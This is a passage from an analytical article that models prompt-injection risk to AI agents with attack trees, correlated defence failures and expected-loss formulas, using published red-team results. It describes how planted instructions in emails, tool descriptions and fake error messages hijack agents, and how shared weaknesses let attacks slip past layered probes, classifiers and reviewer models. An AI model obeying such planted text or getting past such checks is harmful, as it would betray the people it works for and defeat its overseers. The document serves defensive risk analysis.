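In the six-leaf example, an attacker who tries all four ways in hijacks the support agent 10.6% of the time if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. For example, a web page would be just as likely to work after an email has failed.

An agent's vectors are probably not independent. The same model reads emails, web pages, tool outputs and shared documents as text, so a weakness in the model can make all four exploitable. An attacker can also plant the same text in each place, and if the model ignores it in an email, it is probably more likely to ignore it on a web page too. Conditions inside the agent can also affect all the vectors together. For example, if a safety classifier hands a session to a weaker fallback model, every vector becomes easier to exploit.

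### Opposite effects at OR and AND nodes

Take two attacks with success rates p₁ and p₂, and let b be the chance that both succeed in the same case. Then:

- OR: the chance that at least one succeeds is p₁ + p₂ − b
- AND: the chance that both succeed is b

If two attacks are independent, the probability b that both succeed is p₁ × p₂, the product of their individual success probabilities. If they tend to succeed in the same cases (positive correlation), b is larger. The value of an OR node then falls, because the second attack more often succeeds only where the first does too, and the value of an AND node rises by the same number of percentage points.

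Suppose an agent uses its fallback model in half of its sessions. Two attacks each succeed 40% of the time against the fallback model and never against the main one, so each has an overall success rate of 20%. For a given model, the two attacks succeed or fail independently.

| Node | If independent | With the shared fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| OR: at least one attack works | 36% | 32% |
| AND: both attacks work | 4% | 8% |

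Both values move by four percentage points, but the AND value doubles while the OR value falls by only a ninth. The contrast is sharper when attacks rarely succeed. If two attacks have success rates of 5% and 3%, and the second works only in cases where the first does, the OR value falls from 7.85% to 5%, while the AND value rises from 0.15% to 3%, twenty times as high. Wrongly assuming independence therefore tends to overestimate the risk somewhat at an OR node, and can underestimate it severely at an AND node.

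Correlation can also be negative. A clumsy instruction in an email might make the model less likely to follow a better one on a web page. Attacks then succeed together less often than they would if they were independent, and both effects reverse.

The earlier limits for an OR node, the highest rate and the sum of the rates, hold whatever the correlation. An AND node with n steps has limits too:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

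For the support agent, the chance of a hijack is between 5% and 11%, and the chance of getting the data out after a hijack is between 50% and 70%. The chance of the root event is therefore between 2.5% and 7.7%, compared with 6.4% under independence. Multiplying the two steps is valid here because the rates for the ways out come only from runs in which the attacker has already hijacked the model. If the owner had measured both steps separately, over all runs, only the AND limits would apply. For two steps at 10% each, those limits are 0% and 10%, a range too wide to be much help.

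### Two layers that miss the same attacks

An attacker who has to get past two defences faces an AND node. Suppose each defence misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, the second defence adds nothing and 10% get through. The owner cannot tell which case is closer to the truth by testing each defence alone.

Engineers who use fault trees have long dealt with this problem, which they call common-cause failure. One event, such as a flood that reaches both a pump and its spare, disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. The engineer gives the shared cause its own leaf in the tree, separate from the failures that affect only one component.

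The simplest way to put a number on that leaf is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. If two components each fail with probability q, then:

Chance that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Applied to two layers of defence, the formula gives these rates for attacks that get past both:

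| β | Each layer misses 10% | Each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 1.00% |

A β of 10% nearly doubles the combined miss rate of the weaker pair, but multiplies that of the stronger pair by eleven. As layers improve, they rarely miss the same attack by coincidence, so shared failures account for almost all the remaining misses. With a β of 10%, adding a third layer that misses 10% would lower the weaker pair's combined rate from 1.8% to about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if all three layers were independent. If the shared cause defeats every layer, no number of layers can bring the rate below 1%.

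An agent's owner could estimate β by sending the same attacks through both layers and checking what share of one layer's misses the other also missed, after allowing for misses that would overlap by chance. The estimate would apply only to the mix of attacks in the test. A flood that disables two pumps does so by accident, but an attacker who finds a kind of text that both layers miss will send nothing else. Against that attacker, the two layers may stop almost nothing, even if β was low in the test.

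Some shared causes of failure have nothing to do with text. If two controls depend on the same settings file, an attacker who can edit the file may switch off both. That edit then belongs on the tree as a single leaf that bypasses both controls.

### One template, many scenarios

Gray Swan's public competition offers some evidence about attacks that work in many places. Dziemian and colleagues searched its successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts. The largest group contained 63 attacks that one participant had built on a single template. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. No surface had more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked on at least two of the three surfaces.

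The next most widely effective template worked in only eight scenarios. Some texts evidently work much better than others across many settings. This creates positive correlation, because a text that has worked in one place is more likely to be one of the better ones, and so more likely to work elsewhere.

The count does not measure how strong the correlation is, because Dziemian and colleagues grouped only successful attacks and so left out the template's failures. The scenarios were also separate tasks for separate agents, whereas an owner would want to know about several vectors into one agent. The correlation is clearly incomplete, because only one strategy was among the three most successful on more than one surface.

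Successful attacks on two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, increased sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. After someone publishes a good template, several of an owner's leaf values can rise together, which makes the earlier estimates out of date.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 competition models and two others. Attacks that had originally beaten a robust model carried over best. Of the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

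This matters for a common design in which a second model reviews what the first one does. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, followed 16% of all the attacks in the set but at least 44% of those that beat Opus 4.5. An owner who relied on the 16% figure could therefore underestimate how many of those attacks it would miss as a reviewer. The models are old and 44 attacks is a small sample, but the gap is large. A reviewer also has a different job from the agent that the attack was written for, and it may do better if the owner removes a shared cause of failure by showing it only the proposed action and not the planted text.

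### When one attack changes another

Correlation describes how often two attacks succeed in the same cases. Attacks can also change each other's success rates when an attacker combines them. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this for malicious tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The study tested ten agents, each with a different model, on 2,000 cases. The benchmark runs real tools and checks the results, such as whether a file has changed.

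Five of its twelve attack types use a single part of the tool, and seven combine two techniques. In two of these seven, the attacker puts instructions both in the tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool, and in the tool's response, which it reads afterwards. Either instruction alone could cause the harm, so the pair belongs under an OR node.

On average, these two combinations seem to confirm independence. Instructions in the description succeeded 20.2% of the time, responses posing as a user message 45.7%, and responses posing as an error 39.2%. Assuming independence, the union probability, calculated for each agent and then averaged, is 60% for the description with the false user message and 52% for the description with the false error. The measured rates were 56% and 53%.

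The results for single agents are very different. If each attack kept its own success rate when the attacker added the other, the combined rate would have to lie between the higher of the two rates and their sum. Here are four of the agents, for the description with the false error:

| Model | Description alone | False error alone | Possible range if neither rate changes | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
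| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 64.9% | 64.9% to 67.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 66.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 65.9% | 66.9% to 100% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% to 67.6% | 22.1% |

Only Claude 4 Sonnet falls within its range. Across both combinations and all ten agents, 15 of the 20 results fall outside their ranges, eight above and seven below. A few miss by a point or less, which could be chance, but no correlation, however strong, could produce the larger gaps, so the attacks must have changed each other's rates. An instruction in the description may make a later error message that repeats it look routine. It is unclear why the same addition protected Qwen3 8B.

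Testing each vector alone would have been misleading for Llama 3.3 70B. An owner would have given the description a value of zero and might have deleted its leaf, but adding the description to the false error more than doubled the attacker's success rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that combined attacks are stronger than their parts, but their averages support this only for the two combinations above. The other five all succeeded less often than the harmful part did alone. In those five, the attacker has to get the agent to use a particular malicious tool, in most cases instead of a genuine one, before the harmful part can take effect. They are closer to AND nodes, and an extra requirement normally lowers the success rate.

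The steps of these attacks are not independent either. An attacker can praise the malicious tool in its description to get the agent to choose it. With GPT-4o-mini, a false error succeeded 65% of the time alone and 50% when the tool had to compete with others. A tool that asks for unneeded information succeeded 95% of the time alone, but only 5% when it had to compete. If the harmful step worked as often once the tool was chosen, the agent chose the praised tool about three times in four in the first case and about one time in twenty in the second. A likely reason is that the agent can see what information a tool asks for before choosing it, but sees the false error only afterwards.

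All ten models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. A leaf value measured in one attack may not hold in another, so an owner worried about a particular path should test all of it.

### Input probes and the model behind them

In a setting called auto mode, some agents that Anthropic sells have two layers of defence against planted instructions. The first is the prompt injection probes, and the second is an action classifier, which inspects the model's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed".

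This is true in the sense that an attack has to get past each layer, but the layers' failures may still be correlated, and an owner can multiply their miss rates only if the failures are statistically independent. The design gives some reason to expect less overlap than between two input filters, because even if the probe misses a planted instruction, the resulting action still has to pass the other classifier. Attacks that stay close to the agent's normal work could beat both. In Gray Swan's competition, for example, the harmful action was always related to the user's task, so neither the request nor the action had to look unusual.

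The system card's prompt injection tests include no run with the action classifier alone, so they cannot show how far the two layers overlap. The coding tests show how the probes interact with another defence, the model's own resistance. The next table gives success rates per attempt for the newer, stronger version of Shade against models with reasoning on. The last column is the rate with probes divided by the rate without them, which estimates the share of working attacks that the probes missed.

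| Model | Without probes | With probes | Share that got past the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The last column varies widely, so how well the probes worked depended on the model. They stopped four fifths of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. Applying the 23% from Fable 5.1 to Sonnet 5 would predict an attack success rate of 4.4% with probes, but the measured rate was 3.6 times as high.

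One explanation is that subtle attacks tend to get past both the model and the probes. Sonnet 5 resisted most of the attacks by itself, and those that still beat it may have been the subtle ones. Other differences could also contribute. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered many of the requests in the test of Fable 5.1, and the probes may be better at catching attacks that work on Opus 4.8. Anthropic might also tune its probes differently for each model.

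How much the probes help also varies by surface. In computer use, they made no measurable difference for Fable 5.1 or for Opus 5 with reasoning on, though only two and five attacks, respectively, had succeeded without them. Attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5, and about three quarters of those successful attacks still worked with the probes on.

Safeguards can work against each other, as the fallback model's coding results suggest. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

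### Why the probes seem weak in coding and auto mode strong in browsing

For Fable 5.1, the same probes look effective or nearly useless depending on which rate the owner reads:

| Test | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | Probes | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | Probes | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
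| Browsing | Auto mode (both layers) | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes removed about 78% of the successful attempts. They protected 13 scenarios from the older attacker but only two from the newer one, because the newer attacker succeeded far more often than it needed to. A persistent attacker needs only one success per scenario, and the newer one averaged 114 in 200 attempts without probes and still averaged about 26 with them.

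The probes' successes and failures may also have clustered in the older test. The 31 scenarios that the attacker broke without probes had an average of about 24 successes each. If those successes had been evenly spread, and the probes had caught each one independently 78% of the time, almost all 31 scenarios would still have had at least one success, but only 18 did. Anthropic's totals don't show whether many of the scenarios had very few successes to begin with, or whether the probes caught nearly everything in some scenarios and much less in others.

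The browsing result is harder to interpret because that test differed from the coding tests in several ways. For example, the attacker had 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200. Fewer attempts cannot be the whole explanation, because at an attempt-level success rate of 12.80%, a single attempt in each of the 40 coding scenarios would have produced about five successes on average.

The second layer also differs, with probes in coding and auto mode in browsing. Without safeguards, 29 browsing attempts succeeded. If auto mode let through 23% of them, as the probes did in coding, six or seven would still succeed on average. The chance that none would succeed is about one in 1,600 if auto mode catches or misses each attempt independently. If it instead catches either all or none of the attempts in a scenario, there are only ten independent cases, and the chance rises to about 8%. Zero successes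 against Fable 5.1 is therefore weaker evidence than 29 blocked attacks might suggest.

Across Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, about 120 browsing attempts succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode on. The models faced the same set of attacks, so these are not 120 separate pieces of evidence, but auto mode clearly stopped nearly every attack in that set.

The attacks may matter as much as the number of layers. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks for an earlier model, whereas Shade had trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have defeated defences that looked strong on fixed tests, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero. A fair comparison of the two surfaces would need an equally well-prepared attacker on each.

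To find out whether the layers fail independently, a tester would have to run the same attacks with no safeguards, with only the probes, with only the action classifier, and with both. Suppose the probes alone let through 20% of the attacks that work without safeguards, and the classifier alone lets through 10%. If the layers fail independently, 2% would get past both. A measured rate of 8% would mean that the probes miss most of the attacks that the classifier misses. An owner who has only the two separate rates should plan for up to 10%, the miss rate of the better layer, because the probes might not stop any of the attacks that get past the classifier.

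## What can test results say about risk in real use?

A success rate describes what happens once an attack has reached an agent. To estimate what attacks will cost over a year, the agent's owner also has to know how many arrive, how many of them the agent reads, and what a hijacked agent can do. Multiplying these together gives an expected loss:

Expected loss per year = N × e × p × r × h

- N is the number of attacks per year, such as emails with planted instructions.
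- e is the share of those attacks that the agent reads. A spam filter may remove some, and a person may deal with others.
- p is the success rate, the share of attacks the agent reads that hijack the model.
- r is the chance that the hijacked agent can complete the harm with the access and the ways out that it has.
- h is the harm done by one completed attack.

A developer's tests measure p and usually fix e at 100%. In Anthropic's browsing test of Fable 5.1, for example, every scenario exposed the agent to the planted instructions, so the 2.64% success rate applies only to attacks the agent encounters. An owner who applied it to every malicious email in the company's inbox would overstate the loss, because the agent never opens some of them.

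Some tests already include part of r. If a tester counts an attack as successful only when the agent has sent out the data, the success rate already reflects the difficulty of sending it, and multiplying by r would count that difficulty twice. But the test agent had the permissions the tester gave it. An owner whose agent has no way to send data out can set r to zero for data theft, whatever the published rate.

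No benchmark can measure N. An owner can count the planted instructions that a filter catches, but not the ones it misses. N also depends on the other factors, because criminals attack a system more often when attacks on it work and its data are valuable.

### The same test with a stronger attacker

The success rate p belongs to an attacker and a system together. Anthropic's two coding tests of the same models show how much the attacker matters. Both used Shade on the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. These are the attempt-level rates without prompt injection probes, for models with reasoning on:

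| Model | Older Shade | Newer Shade | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | about 65 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 34 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 9 times |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but it was the least safe of the four models against the newer one. An owner who chose Opus 5 for a coding agent based on the first test would have had the wrong model for the newer attacker.

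Switching from the older attacker to the newer one even reversed the effect of reasoning. Against the older attacker, Opus 5 did slightly better with reasoning on (2.68% of attacks succeeded) than off (3.61%), but against the newer one it did worse with reasoning on (90.93%) than off (84.94%). For Sonnet 5, reasoning seemed to hurt a little against the older attacker (0.3% with reasoning, 0.15% without), but it halved the newer attacker's success rate from 40.30% to 19.47%.

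Anthropic replies that the newer Shade reflects a "highly permissive threat model". Gray Swan optimised Shade on the same scenarios that Shade then attacked, an advantage real attackers usually lack. Anthropic therefore regards the result as a stress test, not a forecast.

That is a good reason not to put 90.93% on a leaf for an ordinary criminal. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two columns, because Gray Swan trained the older attacker on the test scenarios too. Longer training may have fitted the newer attacker more closely to those scenarios, or it may be better at attacking coding agents. A tester could separate these explanations by training the attacker on 30 of the scenarios and testing it on the other ten.

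Some real attackers are also closer to Shade's situation than Anthropic's reply suggests, because they can practise on their own copy of a widely used coding agent. They would still have to guess what the victim asks the agent to do.

The system being attacked can change too. The fallback model handled 95% of Fable 5.1's coding requests in the older Shade test, about 64% in the newer one and roughly half in Gray Swan's separate benchmark. The attacks evidently influence which model has to resist them.

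Anthropic produced the published figures for browsing without safeguards by testing Claude Cowork with its probes switched off, to see how the model would do by itself. Customers always have the probes on, so an owner who uses Cowork should start from a rate measured with safeguards.

Anthropic plans to make the newer Shade its main coding test. Attack success rates in future system cards may therefore be far above the older 2.68%, even for models that resist attacks better than Opus 5 does.

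### What a zero proves

In July, The Decoder ran a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on 110 browser scenarios. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, but attacks succeeded in seven scenarios with the safeguards off.

A zero sets an upper limit on the true rate. Let q be the true share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds. The chance of seeing no success in n scenarios is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

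q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Scenarios, all without a success | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, a result that is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. If the true rate were 1%, a third of such tests would still end without a successful attack. The first two rows match the sizes of Anthropic's computer-use and coding tests. Even if no attack succeeded in the computer-use test, attacks could still work in nearly one in five similar scenarios.

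The browsing test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to calculate the limit from the 110 scenarios than from all 1,100 attempts. This gives a limit of 2.7% instead of 0.27%, and it applies to an attacker who makes ten attempts.

A good single value for the leaf lies between 0%, which would remove from the tree a branch that nobody has blocked, and 2.7%, which is close to the worst case. A standard compromise, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one success and one failure to the results, giving 1/112, or 0.9%. It assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, which is probably too pessimistic for a well-defended agent.

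All these figures treat the 110 scenarios as a random sample of what the agent will meet, but Anthropic curated them, and the attacks came from tests of an older model. The sample doesn't cover an attacker who develops new attacks against the current model with auto mode on, and running more of the old attacks would not give an upper limit on that attacker's success rate.

The limit can be far too low, as the coding results for Sonnet 5 without reasoning show. The older Shade failed all 200 attempts in each of 36 scenarios out of 40, which put the limit for each of those 36 at 1.5% per attempt. The newer Shade succeeded in all 40 scenarios, with an average success rate of 40.30%.

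### An example with ranges

Suppose that an insurer's agent reads incoming email and can look up customers' policies. The owner is unsure about every factor in the formula and gives each a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. (The figures are invented.)

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails per year (N) | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Share that the agent reads (e) | 15% | 30% | 60% |
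| Success rate (p) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a hijacked agent gets records out (r) | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Harm per theft (h) | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

A hundredfold range for the success rate may look excessive, but a change of attacker alone moved Opus 5's rate 34-fold.

The middle values give 100 × 30% × 1% × 30% = 0.09 thefts per year, or one every 11 years. At $100,000 each, the expected loss is $9,000 a year. The low values give about $5 a year, and the high values give $18 million. Those extremes are of little use to the owner, because all five factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges.

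A more useful range comes from combining the uncertainties. In this example each high value is a fixed multiple of the middle one, and each low value is the middle divided by the same multiple: 5 for the number of emails, 2 for the two shares, and 10 for the success rate and the harm. If the factors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the multiple for the whole product is:

exp √[(ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²] ≈ 43

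The 90% range for the expected loss is therefore about $200 to $390,000 a year ($9,000 ÷ 43 to $9,000 × 43).

The average over that distribution is about $120,000, more than 13 times the figure from the middle values. The average is so much higher because a loss 43 times that figure raises it far more than a loss 43 times smaller lowers it. An owner who budgets from the middle values alone would spend much too little on defence.

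If better testing let the owner pin down the success rate to within a factor of two each way, the overall multiple would fall only from 43 to 21. The harm per theft contributes as much uncertainty as the success rate, and asking the insurer's lawyers about it might reduce the overall uncertainty more cheaply than another round of test attacks.

The independence assumption also makes the range too narrow, because a technique that raises the success rate will probably attract more attackers. If N and p always rose and fell together, the range would widen to between about $90 and $940,000.

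Comparisons between defences are much more reliable than the estimate of total expected loss. A control that halves the success rate halves the expected loss whatever the other four values are, and one that removes two thirds of the ways to get records out may reduce it further. The owner can often decide which to buy first without knowing whether the loss is nearer $1,000 or $100,000, but needs the total to decide whether either is worth its price.

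### A method from research on misuse

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI developed a fuller version of this calculation. They study misuse, in which people use AI to harm others, and most of their examples are cyberattacks. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do rather than on the harm that results. Their comparison is aviation, where American regulators require that failures preventing safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

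The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by combining types of attacker, target and vector.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of the attack with a success probability for each, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators that might predict how far AI changes them, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark.
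5. Ask experts to estimate each factor for a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of total harm.

For each factor, an expert gives a most likely value and a range, which are used to define a probability distribution. In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for every factor from these distributions, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. It serves the same purpose as the formula with logarithms in the insurer's example, but doesn't require every factor's distribution to have the same convenient shape. The output is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

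Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check such statements against. They argue that numbers at least make errors visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, it was clearly wrong, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market.

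Much of this would also apply to attacks on agents. The first two factors multiply to give N, the attack's steps are a sequential AND node, and the ranges and the simulation need no change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a threat modelling section that covers biological and chemical harm, so developers already do some of the scenario work for misuse.

The baseline would have to change from the one used for misuse, which is the harm that criminals do without AI. The natural comparison for an agent is whatever did the work before, and people also fall for deceptive emails. If the insurer's staff used to lose $80,000 a year this way and the agent is expected to lose $120,000, the agent adds $40,000 a year of risk.

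Indicators are easier to relate to real risk for agents than for misuse. An expert on misuse has to guess how a benchmark score translates into a burglar's or a hacker's success with real victims, whereas the owner of an agent can attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. Experts still have to judge how closely real attackers resemble the one in the test, and they can express that judgement as a mixture. Suppose they think that 1% of attacks on a coding agent running Opus 5 would be as effective as those from the newer version of Shade, and the rest as effective as those from the older version. The success rate is then 1% × 90.93% + 99% × 2.68% = 3.6%. If they put the share of strong attacks at 10%, the rate is 11.5%. Almost all the disagreement about the leaf is then about this share, which experts can debate directly.

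A simulation also has to account for steps that are not independent. It can do this by first drawing the shared cause at random (which attacker, which model answers), then using the rates for that case.

Risk estimates also depend on whose losses they count. Murray and colleagues estimate damage across society, while an owner cares about one deployment. A developer falls between the two because thousands of customers may run the same model. The total expected loss is the sum of those customers' expected losses, but one attack text that works against all of them could cause most of a decade's losses in a week.

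### What developers publish

A reader who wants to calculate system risk needs more than a headline rate. In February 2026, VentureBeat treated it as news that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 separated rates by surface, attempt count and safeguards. The September card for Fable 5.1 goes further, but still leaves gaps:

| What the reader needs | What Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 contains |
|---|---|
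| Rates by vector | Rates by surface, without separating emails, web pages and files |
| Attempt count | 1, 10 and 15 in Gray Swan's benchmark, 10 in browsing, 200 with Shade |
| Safeguard setting | Results with and without probes, or with auto mode |
| Attacker | Who or what wrote the attacks, and which models they practised on |
| Raw counts | Scenarios broken in each test, but not the successes in each scenario |
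| Whole chains | No attacks that cross sessions, agents or surfaces |

Each row matters to the arithmetic. Without raw counts, a reader can't tell a zero in 14 scenarios from a zero in 3,000.

The model's settings belong in the third row. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used reasoning, because a default in Anthropic's service had changed. Nobody could have found this error from the percentages alone. Anthropic disclosed it and corrected the figures.

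OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about two pages on prompt injection, beside its jailbreak tests. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published two days earlier, has nine, with separate parts for coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's card also has a section on how the model engages with messages from outside agents, which is close to the delegation branch of an attack tree, but it appears under alignment instead of security. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again places prompt injection beside jailbreaks. For Google's models, Anthropic's card includes an outside measurement, Gray Swan's result for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

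Published figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, with a new card that has its own section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An owner who upgrades the model also has to replace the tree's leaf values.

Results for whole chains would be the most valuable addition, and developers could collect many of them from tests they already run. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent reads the planted instruction 900 times, follows it 45 times, reaches the records 30 times and sends them out 12 times. The whole attack succeeds 1.2% of the time. The same counts give the success rate for each later step once the previous one has succeeded: 5% for the hijack, 67% for reaching the records and 40% for sending them out. An owner with tighter controls could replace the figure for one step with their own. If their agent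 sends the records out only 10% of the times it reaches them, the whole attack succeeds 0.3% of the time.
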